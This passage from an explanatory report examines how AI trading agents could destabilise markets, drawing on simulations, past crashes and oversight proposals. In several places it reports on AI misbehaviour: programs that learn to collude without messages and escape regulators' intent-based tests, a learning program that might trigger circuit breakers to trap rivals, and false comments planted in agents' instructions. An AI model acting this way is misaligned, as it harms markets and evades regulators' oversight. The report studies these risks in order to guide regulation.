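If θ is 0.6 and nobody withdraws, staying pays 1.20. If the other 29 active investors all withdraw, staying pays 0.79. At this θ, an investor should stay if fewer than 20 others are likely to withdraw, and withdraw if more are. Withdrawing is best whatever the others do when θ is below 0.5, and staying is best whatever they do when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, a run can happen just because everyone expects one.

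Anand and colleagues first filled the fund with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. The programs coordinated almost perfectly, all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. The researchers then added default risk, so that the fund's investments returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was the same as before, but mass withdrawals now occurred at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying is always the better choice.

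The cause is a learning bias like the one that made Dou and colleagues' speculators trade cautiously. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth 1.6 on average, and a program that has learned this stores 1.6 in its table. Each default multiplies that entry by 0.9. After five defaults in a row the entry is 0.94, less than the certain 1 from withdrawing, so the program withdraws. Such a run is rare, but training lasted 500,000 rounds, and a program that has switched may never learn that staying was better. Each withdrawal also lowers the payoff for the programs that stay, which pushes them to withdraw too.

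The bias raised the speculators' profits, but in the fund it cost the programs money. The size of the losses affected whether the programs withdrew. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, they no longer withdrew in the range where staying is always better.

Anand and colleagues then replaced the Q-learning programs with LLM agents, all running DeepSeek R1 with identical instructions. Default risk had almost no effect on their choices, because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from unlucky outcomes. The agents all made the same choice when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, but they split when it was in between. Some stayed because they expected the rest to stay, while others withdrew because they assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave, or because they were preparing for the worst.

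The agents' written reasoning almost always contained the correct break-even number of withdrawals, so their payoff calculations matched and only their predictions of one another's behavior differed. Thirty copies of one model with the same instructions made different decisions, which weakens the argument that an institution can use its own program's output to predict rivals that use the same model.

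Disagreement can limit a run. If θ is 0.6 and 15 of the 30 investors withdraw, those who stay receive 1.07, more than they would get by leaving. But disagreement also makes the outcome harder to predict. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik calls LLMs the safer choice for stability and describes the Q-learning programs as better coordinated but riskier.

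The LLM agents reasoned more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. They all concluded that the others would withdraw if their readings fell below some cutoff. Their actions still varied because their readings differed, and at a θ of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed. The overall level of withdrawals closely matched what economic theory predicts.

These results come from a single language model making a one-time choice, with no memory of earlier crises. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money but kept the same payoffs, fewer agents chose the equivalent of withdrawing. The wording of a firm's instructions could therefore make its agents more or less likely to join a run.

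### Likeness that forecasts may hide

Most of these studies compare what models predict or do. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) argue that two programs can disagree in normal times and still be alike in a way that matters during a crisis. In their model, a program turns raw market data into a set of features, called its representation of the market. It then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a forecast.

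Suppose two programs reduce the market to the same two features, the recent price trend and volatility. Program A gives the trend a weight of 0.5 and program B gives it −0.3, so A follows trends and B bets against them. Both give volatility a weight of −0.2.

| Market | Trend | Volatility | A's forecast return | B's forecast return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 1 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Stressed | −1 | 10 | −2.5 | −1.7 |

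In the calm market, A buys from B, and a regulator comparing their forecasts would conclude that they differ. Under stress, volatility dominates both forecasts, and both programs sell. If the real danger is that lenders are about to raise margins, both programs will miss it, because neither has a feature that could detect it.

Qiu and Han express the connection as an upper limit on disagreement:

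difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in representations

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. As the representations converge, the second term shrinks, and only different weights can keep the forecasts apart. But a limit on disagreement does not mean that disagreement will shrink under stress. If B's weight on volatility were +0.2 instead of −0.2, its forecast in the stressed market would be +2.3, and the two programs would disagree more than they did when the market was calm. The result depends on whether the programs give similar weights to the features that dominate in a crisis.

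This is theory, and Qiu and Han present its consequences for volatility and crashes as hypotheses. They propose simulating groups of programs whose forecasts are equally similar, but whose representations are more similar in some groups than in others. If the groups with more similar representations proved less stable, comparing forecasts in normal markets would understate the danger.

### When likeness helps and when it harms

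The calculations above compare similar AI traders with independent ones, but human investors are not independent either. A predictable error in the average forecast exists only because many people make the same mistake. So replacing people with AI traders that are all alike can still improve prices if the AI traders' shared error is smaller than the human one or unrelated to it.

Suppose human investors as a group typically misjudge a share's value by $4 and AI traders as a group by $3, and that the price is the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by how much money each group controls.

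| Share of money that AI traders control | Typical pricing error if the two groups' errors are unrelated | Typical pricing error if both groups make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Half | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| All | $3.00 | $3.00 |

If human and machine errors are unrelated, prices are more accurate with a mixture of people and machines than with either alone. The first AI traders improve the market because their errors differ from people's, even if the AI traders are all alike. Their likeness does harm only when they control most of the money (more than 64% in this example), because fewer people are then left to offset their shared error. If machines make the same errors as people, the benefit of mixing them disappears. Zhang's three models were optimistic, which suggests that human and machine errors do overlap, at least for large American companies.

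In a crash, traders' average accuracy matters less than who is able to buy. AI traders that all recognise a share as cheap can stop a fall if they have cash, and in that case more likeness is better. They deepen the fall if they all act on the same false report or, like the Q-learning programs, have all learned to leave too early. Language models may be less likely to sell together in a panic than the warnings suggest. When the Nasdaq-100 index fell 19.7% between 7 October and 20 November 2026, Zhang's models did not switch to selling as a group. Claude still recommended buying in nearly all its calls, while DeepSeek switched to selling much more often.

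But buying together is also risky. If funds had followed the buy calls during that decline, borrowed four-fifths of the money they invested, and held shares that fell as much as the index, they would have lost 98.5% of their own capital. Their lenders would have forced them to sell long before their losses grew that large, regardless of the models' output.

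## What past crashes show about automated trading

Automated traders have made the same trades at the same time in several market crashes since the 1980s. Those traders followed rules that people had written, so the crashes are a poor guide to how learning programs would behave. The crashes are better evidence of what happens to prices when many traders act alike, and of how long the damage lasts.

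### October 1987: a rule that sold into falls

Large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. A computer model set how much of a fund to hold in shares, with less after prices fell and more after they rose. The insurers usually traded stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was cheaper than trading the shares themselves (Carlson, 2006, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

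Suppose a fund worth 100 million dollars must never fall below 80 million. Under a simplified version of the rule, it holds 3 dollars of shares for every dollar it has above that floor, so it starts with 60 million in shares. If share prices drop by 10%, its shares are worth 54 million and the whole fund is worth 94 million. The rule now allows only 42 million in shares, so the fund has to sell 12 million. One fund can do this without moving the market. But a member of the task force that investigated the crash recalls, in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, that portfolio insurance covered 60 to 90 billion dollars of shares. If funds worth that much had all followed the simplified rule, they would have had to sell 7 to 11 billion after a 10% fall.

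The decline began on Wednesday 14 October. The US government announced a larger trade deficit than investors expected, and a congressional committee proposed ending tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday evening the S&P 500 had lost more than 9% in a week, and the insurers had not yet made some of the sales their models required. Carlson reports that some aggressive institutions anticipated these sales and sold first. Dou and colleagues' programs learned a similar strategy for falling markets, but here people used it against a publicly known rule. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported fears that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout.

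On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, and futures on it fell by 29%. Ten sellers accounted for half of the futures volume outside market-making, and many of them were portfolio insurers. At 10 a.m. shares that made up 30% of the index had still not opened for trading, so the published index relied on old prices and was too high. Index arbitrageurs, who trade on gaps between futures and shares, sold shares to profit from a gap that was partly due to these old prices. When they found out that the shares had sold for less than they expected, they bought futures to cover themselves, which caused a brief rally and added to the confusion.

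The greatest threat to the wider financial system came from the way traders settled their losses. The futures exchange's clearing house, which handles payments between the two sides of each trade, collected cash from everyone whose position had lost money before it paid those who had gained. A trader whose gains and losses cancelled out still had to pay the losses first. By noon on Tuesday the clearing house had not paid two of its members what it owed them, and false rumours that the exchange could not pay kept some investors out of the market.

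Before trading opened that day, the Federal Reserve promised to supply liquidity. It also privately encouraged banks to keep lending, according to its website Federal Reserve History. Companies announced share buybacks, and by late afternoon prices were rising steadily. The American economy kept growing the next year, although share prices took about two years to regain their peak.

Economists still disagree about how much of the fall to blame on portfolio insurance. Carlson writes that "some have argued" that program trading did harm, and also points to margin calls and the lack of reliable information. Investors had ordinary reasons to sell, since shares were expensive and interest rates were rising. Markets also fell steeply in countries where portfolio insurance was rare.

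### August 2007: many funds with the same trades

The losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 are the closest precedent for many AI traders exploiting the same human errors. These funds choose shares with computer models. The hardest-hit funds balanced the shares they owned with shares they had sold short, which was supposed to protect them from movements in the whole market.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The strategy makes money when investors overreact and prices then reverse. It also earns money by supplying liquidity, because it buys what others are eager to sell.

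Before trading costs, the strategy returned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.15% in 2006. Supporters of the optimistic view would expect this decline as more traders compete to correct an error, though Khandani and Lo also cite better technology and calmer markets. To earn as much in 2006 as in 2000, a fund needed positions almost three times as large for each dollar of its own money. Many funds borrowed more for this reason, so competition made them more fragile as it removed the mispricing.

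| Date in August 2007 | Return of the test strategy |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls on investments hurt by the subprime mortgage crisis. The shares it had owned fell and the shares it had sold short rose, so every fund with similar positions lost money. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which increased the losses. The overall stock market moved little on the Tuesday and Wednesday. The following week, the financial press reported that some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds had lost 5% to 30% since the start of the month.

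Borrowing determined who benefited from Friday's recovery. Suppose a fund with 25 million dollars of its own money held 100 million in shares and had sold another 100 million short, giving it a leverage of eight. It would have lost 6.85 million over the three bad days. If it kept its positions, it would have regained 5.92 million on Friday and lost less than 1 million overall. But with only 18.15 million of capital left, a lender that capped leverage at eight would have made it cut both positions by about 27%. The fund would then have regained only 4.3 million and lost about 2.55 million overall, or 10% of its capital, even though the strategy itself had recovered most of its losses.

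The same test strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, another bad month for hedge funds. Khandani and Lo think that by 2007 far more money was following such strategies, with more borrowing, and that few managers realised how crowded their trades were. Models working separately had led funds to hold overlapping positions, so trouble in mortgages could spread to unrelated shares.

Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because it rests on indirect evidence. Their second study (Khandani and Lo, 2011) used transactions data and dated the selling earlier, with a 45-minute burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that traders who normally acted as market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August. The quantitative funds' strategies had supplied some of the market's liquidity, so the funds' retreat removed buyers just as the need for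 them grew.

### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

Shortly after 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Investors were already worried about European government debt. The company's algorithm set its selling rate at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, took many of these contracts and soon resold them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which compared this trading to a game of "hot potato". In 14 seconds the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's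 volume, regardless of who was trading. Those 27,000 contracts would therefore have added 2,430 to its target for the next minute, even though few had found a lasting buyer.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. At the low, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price rose 6.4% in 23 minutes. Some individual shares kept falling after the pause because stop-loss orders met almost no buyers. In 20 minutes, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their starting prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

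Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash* (2010), using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders made up 29% of the day's volume. Together, these accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, about 5% of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell, so they could not have absorbed the order.

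Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders often bought or sold the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, which left slower market makers holding positions that were losing value. This speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but on 6 May it accelerated a fall that was already under way. The high-frequency traders' holdings followed almost the same pattern that day as on the three days before. A regulator who had watched them only in calm markets would therefore have seen much the same behaviour but not the danger. Testing AI traders only in calm conditions could miss the danger in the same way.

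Five years later, the authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao used a program that kept large sell orders a few steps above the market price and changed them more than 81,000 times that day. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. They sent other traders and their algorithms a false signal of how much selling was coming.

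Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders. But Sarao's program cancelled its orders about five minutes before the low, so those orders cannot directly explain the steepest part of the fall. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports a sentence of a year's home detention and describes the trades only as something that "may have contributed". The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, contested the official account of the mutual fund company's role (Fortune, 2016). Two weeks after the crash, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), told a Senate committee that its markets "functioned properly".

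### 15 October 2014: a spike without a clear trigger

The 2010 crash had an obvious large seller, but investigators found nothing comparable when prices jumped in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the bond's price rose by roughly 1.4% and then fell. The yield's range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Since 1998, the daily range had been wider only three times, each time after important news about monetary policy.

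The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with four other agencies, found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, but the surprise was modest and the spike came an hour later. Many investors had also borrowed to bet on a popular forecast that interest rates would rise. When rates fell instead in September and early October, they closed these bets by buying, which probably pushed yields down over those weeks and on the day itself. But traders' overall positions changed little during the 12 minutes, so a rush to close the bets does not explain the spike.

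Liquidity had fallen sharply in the hour before. High-speed trading firms, which accounted for more than half of the volume, posted smaller orders but kept their buying and selling prices close together. Banks widened the gap between theirs, and for a time they offered almost no bonds for sale on the main electronic platforms. Trading never stopped and volume reached a record, so volume was a poor measure of liquidity in 2014, as it had been for the selling algorithm in 2010.

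Trading was also concentrated, which is relevant to the argument about similar models. The ten most active high-speed firms carried out more than 90% of trading by firms of that type in the bonds themselves. A few firms that changed their behaviour together could therefore change the whole market's depth, although the U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies found that the firms used more than one strategy. The agencies asked, but did not settle, whether high-speed trading had improved liquidity on ordinary days in exchange for rare but severe disruptions.

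### False news in April 2013

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. American share indices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the story.

This is the simplest real example of a shared false signal, the danger that Ross and colleagues simulated by planting false comments in their agents' instructions. Programs that scan the news for alarming words probably made some of the first sales, but people read the message too, and we cannot tell from the speed of the fall how much of the selling was automatic. The error did little damage because anyone could check it. Ross and colleagues' agents had no way to check the comments planted in their instructions.

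### How trading halts performed

The five-second pause in E-mini futures trading in May 2010 is the best evidence that a halt can stop a crash. The futures stopped falling as soon as trading resumed. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that a pause stops traders from racing to sell and lets them offer to buy at the same time. The pause covered only the futures, so it did not stop individual shares from falling.

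The 1987 crash gives mixed evidence on trading halts. Early on the Monday afternoon, traders heard that the SEC's chairman might discuss a brief halt with the New York Stock Exchange. According to Carlson, some sold because they feared that a closure would trap them in their positions. Economists call selling ahead of a possible halt the magnet effect. On Tuesday, the main futures and options exchanges suspended trading in stock-index contracts around midday. Share prices started to rise, then fell again when the futures market reopened just after one o'clock. One explanation for the rise is that falling futures prices had continually signalled further declines in shares, and the suspension removed that signal.

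The market-wide circuit breakers that American exchanges introduced after 1987 have worked less well when prices fell for a lasting reason. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, they halted share trading on four days, yet prices kept falling until 23 March. China's breakers, introduced in January 2016, did worse. They closed the market early on two of their first four days, and the regulator suspended them after many investors complained that they encouraged panic selling.

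A quick recovery after a halt also does not prove that the halt caused it. In 2014 the electronic platforms for US government bonds had no circuit breakers, and the price still returned within 12 minutes. A halt seems to help most when a price has fallen because buyers are temporarily absent, and it cannot do much when the price has fallen because of bad news that is true.

Brunnermeier considers circuit breakers useful against past flash crashes because they halt trading, which gives people time to work out what has happened and start buying. But he warns that a learning program could exploit the halts. For example, it might trigger one to trap its rivals, or take a position that will profit when trading resumes. Circuit breakers that steadied markets when programs were simpler could then destabilize them.

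### Why most flash crashes did not become crises

The episodes differed in what the traders had in common, and even more in how much borrowed money was at stake.

| Episode | What traders shared | Role of borrowing | Who supplied less liquidity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | A rule to sell after falls | Record margin calls | Exhausted market makers, and index arbitrageurs on the second day | About two years |
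| August 2007 | Similar positions | Large, and probably the cause of the first sales | The quantitative funds and other market makers | Mostly within days, for funds that kept their positions |
| May 2010 | The same order book and similar reactions to it | No central role in the official account | Market makers and high-frequency traders | 23 minutes |
| April 2013 | A false news report | No known role | Not established | Minutes |
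| October 2014 | Thin markets after a popular bet on rates went wrong | Some, mainly in the weeks before | Banks and high-speed firms | Within the same 12 minutes |

A brief fall does little harm if prices recover before anyone has to pay. The trader in the earlier example, with a leverage of ten, loses half of their capital when prices fall 5%. In May 2010 such a trader would have lost about half by 2:45 p.m. and had nearly all of it back by 3:08. In 1987 the futures exchange gave investors an hour to meet a margin call made during the day. With the same deadline, a call made at the bottom of the 2010 crash would have come due after the market had recovered. If a lender's program had sold the trader's holdings as soon as the margin fell short, the loss would have been permanent, and the sale would have pushed the price down further. Faster lending systems could therefore make flash crashes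 more dangerous even if the trading programs did not change.

Buyers also returned quickly in 2010 because some traders recognised that prices were wrong. Opportunistic traders and long-term investors, many attracted by the low prices, bought from the mutual fund company and other sellers. In 1987 investors had better reasons to doubt that shares had become cheap, and confusion about prices made it hard to tell. A crash caused by AI traders would be more likely to last if potential buyers used the same models as the sellers.

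The harm from a crash also depends on how important the market is. The quantitative funds' losses in 2007 were severe, but they fell mostly on the funds' investors, and ordinary lending did not depend on the funds' trades. The financial crisis that followed came from mortgages and the institutions that had borrowed to hold them. A long disruption in US government bonds would be more serious, because other markets use the bonds' yields as a benchmark and investors use the bonds to limit their risks. The October 2014 disruption lasted only 12 minutes, which was too short to show what a long one would do.

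A shared trading rule came closest to causing a systemic crisis in the crash of 1987, which Carlson calls a "major systemic shock". Correlated selling was large relative to the market, lasted for days, and led to demands for cash that threatened the payment system. The wider economy escaped serious damage partly because the central bank acted before banks stopped lending. A modern flash crash would probably threaten the financial system only if it also combined lasting losses, borrowed money and doubts about whether those who lost money could pay.

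### What changes when the programs learn

Some of these lessons apply however a program makes its decisions. A margin call has the same effect on a fund whether an old formula or a language model chose its shares, and overlapping positions are dangerous in both cases. The evidence from 2007 applies especially well to AI traders that correct human errors, because competition may also push them to borrow more.

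Programs that learn their own strategies are harder to predict than the insurers of 1987, because outsiders knew the insurers' rule and could roughly predict their sales. Brunnermeier gives the example of a program trained on decades of falling interest rates, which might learn simply to hold long-term bonds because that had always been profitable. It would look skilful until rates rose. If many firms had trained their programs on the same decades, they could all hold the same losing position even though no one had written a rule telling them to.

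Learning could also prevent some of the old failures. The algorithm in May 2010 kept selling into a collapsing market because it was not designed to take price into account. A better program might have waited, and a language model might have checked other news sources before selling on the false report of 2013. But Anand and colleagues' Q-learning programs learned to withdraw from a sound fund after bad luck, without a fixed rule requiring it. We cannot tell from the historical cases which kind of behaviour would be more common.

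### Attributing a fall to AI

The official warnings from 2025 and 2026 described earlier mostly treat a crash caused by AI trading agents as a future risk. The fall in American share prices on 23 February 2026 shows how hard such a crash would be to recognise. The day before, the investment research firm Citrini Research had published an essay set in 2028, in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. The Dow Jones Industrial Average then dropped by more than 800 points, or less than 2%.

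The order of events makes it plausible that the essay contributed, but other news came out at the same time. Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise old business software, and shares in IBM, which earns money from such systems, fell sharply. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare, minute by minute, when different shares fell and when investors received each piece of news.

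Even if fear of AI caused the whole decline, that would not show that AI traders caused it. An alarming essay about AI can lead people to sell, and programs can sell for reasons unrelated to AI. To blame AI traders, investigators would need to know which orders came from them, whether the programs had responded to the same text, and whether human investors would have sold as much without them. After the 2010 crash, regulators took almost five years to charge Sarao, even though they had records of the account behind every E-mini trade. Such records do not show which model chose an order.

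## Proposals for overseeing AI traders

Under existing rules, firms are checked one at a time, so many firms making the same trade can go unnoticed. Academics have proposed most of the remedies, while central banks have mainly raised questions and begun experiments. Some proposals would measure or reduce how similar AI traders are. Others would make collusion harder or limit the damage once a crash has begun.

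### Auditing traders together

Ross and colleagues want regulators to audit how closely the models in a whole population are correlated, in addition to testing each model. Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, argues that without a joint audit, every trader can pass its own test while the market becomes fragile.

Aldridge's test for a single trader compares the trader's positions with price changes. A strategy that tends to buy when prices rise and sell when they fall uses up liquidity, and one that does the opposite supplies it. The auditor needs to see only the trades and prices, not the trader's program. Aldridge tried the test on a small neural network that traded American shares and classified it as a user of liquidity. The test does not show why the network trades that way.

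The same test gives each strategy a cost, which is how much worse it does than a benchmark. To get the joint cost of N traders, Aldridge multiplies the sum of their costs by

multiplier = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the strategies' variation that comes from common factors, such as interest rates. Suppose a regulator allows each of 100 firms a cost of 2 million dollars, and each has a cost of 1 million. Every firm passes, and the costs add up to 100 million. If ρ is 0.3, the multiplier is 30.7 and the joint cost is about 3 billion.

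The size of this multiplier is doubtful. Aldridge defines the joint cost as the sum of the traders' own costs, which leaves out any effect of one trader on another. The theorem then adds such effects without deriving them from the definition. Aldridge also had no data on how alike AI traders are, so the paper instead uses the share of individual stocks' movements that the whole market explains, which was 27% in normal years and 61% in the spring of 2020. But the warning about separate audits does not depend on the multiplier. In the earlier example, nine short sellers each passed their own broker's check with orders that together came to almost 400 million dollars.

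Aldridge proposes that the regulator cap each firm's position if likeness rises too far, with the cap inversely proportional to ρ. This could make a crisis worse. If ρ rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and nothing else changed, the cap would fall by 56%, and every firm at its limit would have to sell at the same time.

### Variety in models or variety in rules

Another remedy is to require variety among trading programs. Brunnermeier suggests that regulators insist on different types, because some coordinate more easily than others. Aldridge would require strategies that respond to different market factors. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested a related idea, a wider spread of model suppliers, and found that it did nothing to prevent market-wide selling.

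Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings, held in cash and 20 large American shares. The underlying price movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' orders move prices further. The agents' views of which shares will do well are correlated, most strongly between agents that use the same supplier's model. Under automatic risk rules that run daily, half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve them when a client's losses pass 15%. In the main version, the agents hold 5% of the market and 80.5% of them use one supplier, matching the leading chatbot's share of use in September 2026.

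Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Always-active agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by agents with the same views that reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates.

The table shows how each safeguard affected these falls and client welfare, which is the steady annual return a client would accept in place of the uncertain one.

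| Safeguard | Change in the agents' worst falls | Change in client welfare (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers | 0% | +0.03 |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% | −0.02 |
| Capping agents' trades on days of heavy one-way trading | −35% | 0.00 |
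| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

The combination reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% when Kohli changed the model's assumptions. Its effect on clients was less consistent, so the safest conclusion is that it had no measurable cost to them. Adding noise, which Ross and colleagues list as a possible way to make models less alike, was expensive because it made the agents trade far more often.

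Supplier variety failed because agents in this model mostly act on their views by selling one share and buying another. Agents with the same views crowd into the same shares but stay in the market. The risk rules make them sell everything at once, whichever AI model they use.

Different settings spread those sales out. Suppose every client has a volatility target of 12%, and volatility rises from 12% to 15%. Each agent then cuts its holdings to 12/15 of their normal size, so all the agents sell a fifth of their shares at once. If instead half of the clients have a target of 10% and half have 14%, the 10% group has already sold some shares by the time volatility reaches 12%. The rise to 15% then makes the two groups sell about 17% and 7% of their normal holdings, an average of 12% instead of 20%. Varied settings did little for rules that respond to losses. Slower selling worked better for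 those rules.

Supplier variety did help when only one supplier's model failed. A false pessimistic signal lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached only the dominant supplier's agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal suppliers. When it reached every supplier's agents, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, regardless of the number of suppliers.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents holding 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the agents deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three safeguards. In the 2008 replay, they made the low slightly less deep because they had sold early and begun to buy back before prices reached the bottom.

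These results depend on the simulation's design. Its agents follow simple rules and do not run language models. It contains no arbitrageurs who might buy cheap shares or sell ahead of the agents, and no investors with borrowed money. The finding about suppliers also depends on the agents having views that mostly lead them to move money between shares. Funds that shared a market forecast like Bianchi and colleagues' could all sell at once without any risk rule. Regulators therefore have good reason to look at both risk rules and models.

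### Measuring likeness without exposing trades

A joint audit needs data from competing firms, which do not want to reveal their trades. Kohli proposes a method that requires only totals. Each firm converts its clients' net trades to a common scale, on which a typical trade has a size of 1, and adds them up. The firms then disguise their totals in a way that cancels out when the regulator combines them. For example, one firm adds a secret number to its total and another subtracts the same number. If S is the combined total for N clients, then

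effective number of independent clients = N² / average of S²

If 1,000 clients trade independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel, S² averages 1,000 and the effective number is 1,000. If the correlation between their trades is 0.5, S² averages about 500,000, and the 1,000 clients are equivalent to only two independent traders. Kohli also adds a little random noise to protect clients' privacy. With 100,000 clients, even the strictest privacy setting changed the result by a median of only 0.2%.

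But the effective number may be the wrong measure to watch. Kohli created 240 simulated markets with different settings and used data from the first half of each to forecast the agents' worst falls in the second half. The correlation between agents' trades explained only 1% of the differences between markets, and the concentration of suppliers explained none. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and an index combining the size of the agents' net trades with volatility and price impact explained 56%.

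This makes sense, because correlation shows whether trades go in the same direction but not how large they are. The index's average error was still 0.39 percentage points, compared with a median fall of 0.87%. Kohli also tested it only on markets from the same simulator.

### Stress tests with simulated agents

Central banks already run exercises in which financial firms respond to an imaginary crisis and then to each other's responses. Breeden wants to use AI agents in such exercises, perhaps in a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation that copies its participants and their connections.

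The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is running the most concrete official experiment, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Some portfolio managers in its simulated market will follow fixed rules, and others will be LLM agents. The researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to limits over time, to find out which conditions make decisions more or less correlated.

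According to a poster, the BIS's *Project Logos* also aims to study how stress amplifies the effects and to explore ways of changing the agents' behaviour. It should produce a working prototype and a report. In June 2026 the BIS listed it as ongoing, without results. The managers with fixed rules will be a useful comparison, because Kohli's simulation suggests that simple risk rules can do more damage than the models' outputs.

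Breeden also wants to explore whether agents could have public-policy goals as well as private ones. For example, a firm could reduce its agent's reward for selling into a market with few buyers. Ouyang and Sui's experiments suggest that instructions can make LLM agents steadier. But a firm that restrained its own agent would lose money to rivals that did not, so the authorities would probably have to impose the same goals on every firm. Sharing goals might also make the agents behave more alike.

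Brunnermeier doubts that simulations can show how markets will behave, because the results may change with each new model version, prompt or tool and with each change in policy. He considers simulations useful for exploring scenarios but not for predicting what AI traders will do.

### Liability for outcomes

Goldstein explains that regulators look for communication or intent because people would struggle to sustain collusion without explicit coordination. Programs that learn to collude without messages would escape this test, but Goldstein does not propose a specific replacement.

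Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for outcomes and reversing the burden of proof. If a regulator showed that trading had produced a result typical of collusion, the firms would have to prove that their programs had not colluded.

A collusive outcome is hard to recognise because a high profit does not prove collusion. In the earlier example, each member of the three-trader cartel earned 1.33 million dollars. If only two traders had noticed the analysts' error and they had competed honestly, each would have earned about 1.78 million. To identify the cartel, the regulator would have to know how many firms had found the error and what it cost them to find it.

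Dou and colleagues found that programs can also restrain their trading because bad luck during training made them too cautious. Liability for outcomes would apply to the owners of these programs too. This may be reasonable if the aim is to protect the market rather than punish wrongdoing, since the harm is the same. But a firm can prevent this harm only if it can foresee it, and it cannot test its program against rivals' secret programs.

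### How a batch auction blunts retaliation

Brunnermeier would also redesign markets to make collusion harder to sustain. On most exchanges, an order trades as soon as it meets a matching one. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange instead collects orders for a short time, perhaps a second, and then fills them at the single price that balances supply and demand.

Suppose one of the three cartel members sells twice its agreed amount. In a continuous market, the price starts to fall while it is still selling, and the other two programs can retaliate at once by selling aggressively. In a batch auction, the cheating program sells its whole amount before the others can react. They must wait for the next auction, and they cannot tell from the single price which program cheated.

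The delay matters because, in the example, cheating earns an extra $0.44 million each time, while each round of punishment costs the cheater $0.33 million. If the others respond after three trades instead of one, it takes four rounds of punishment just to cancel the gain.

Brunnermeier suggests two further changes. Exchanges could end each auction at a random moment, so that programs could not wait until the last millisecond to respond to their rivals' orders. They could also publish less detailed data. In the example, the price is 108 dollars if everyone cooperates and 107.33 if one member cheats. If the exchange rounded prices to the nearest 2 dollars before publishing them, both would appear as 108.

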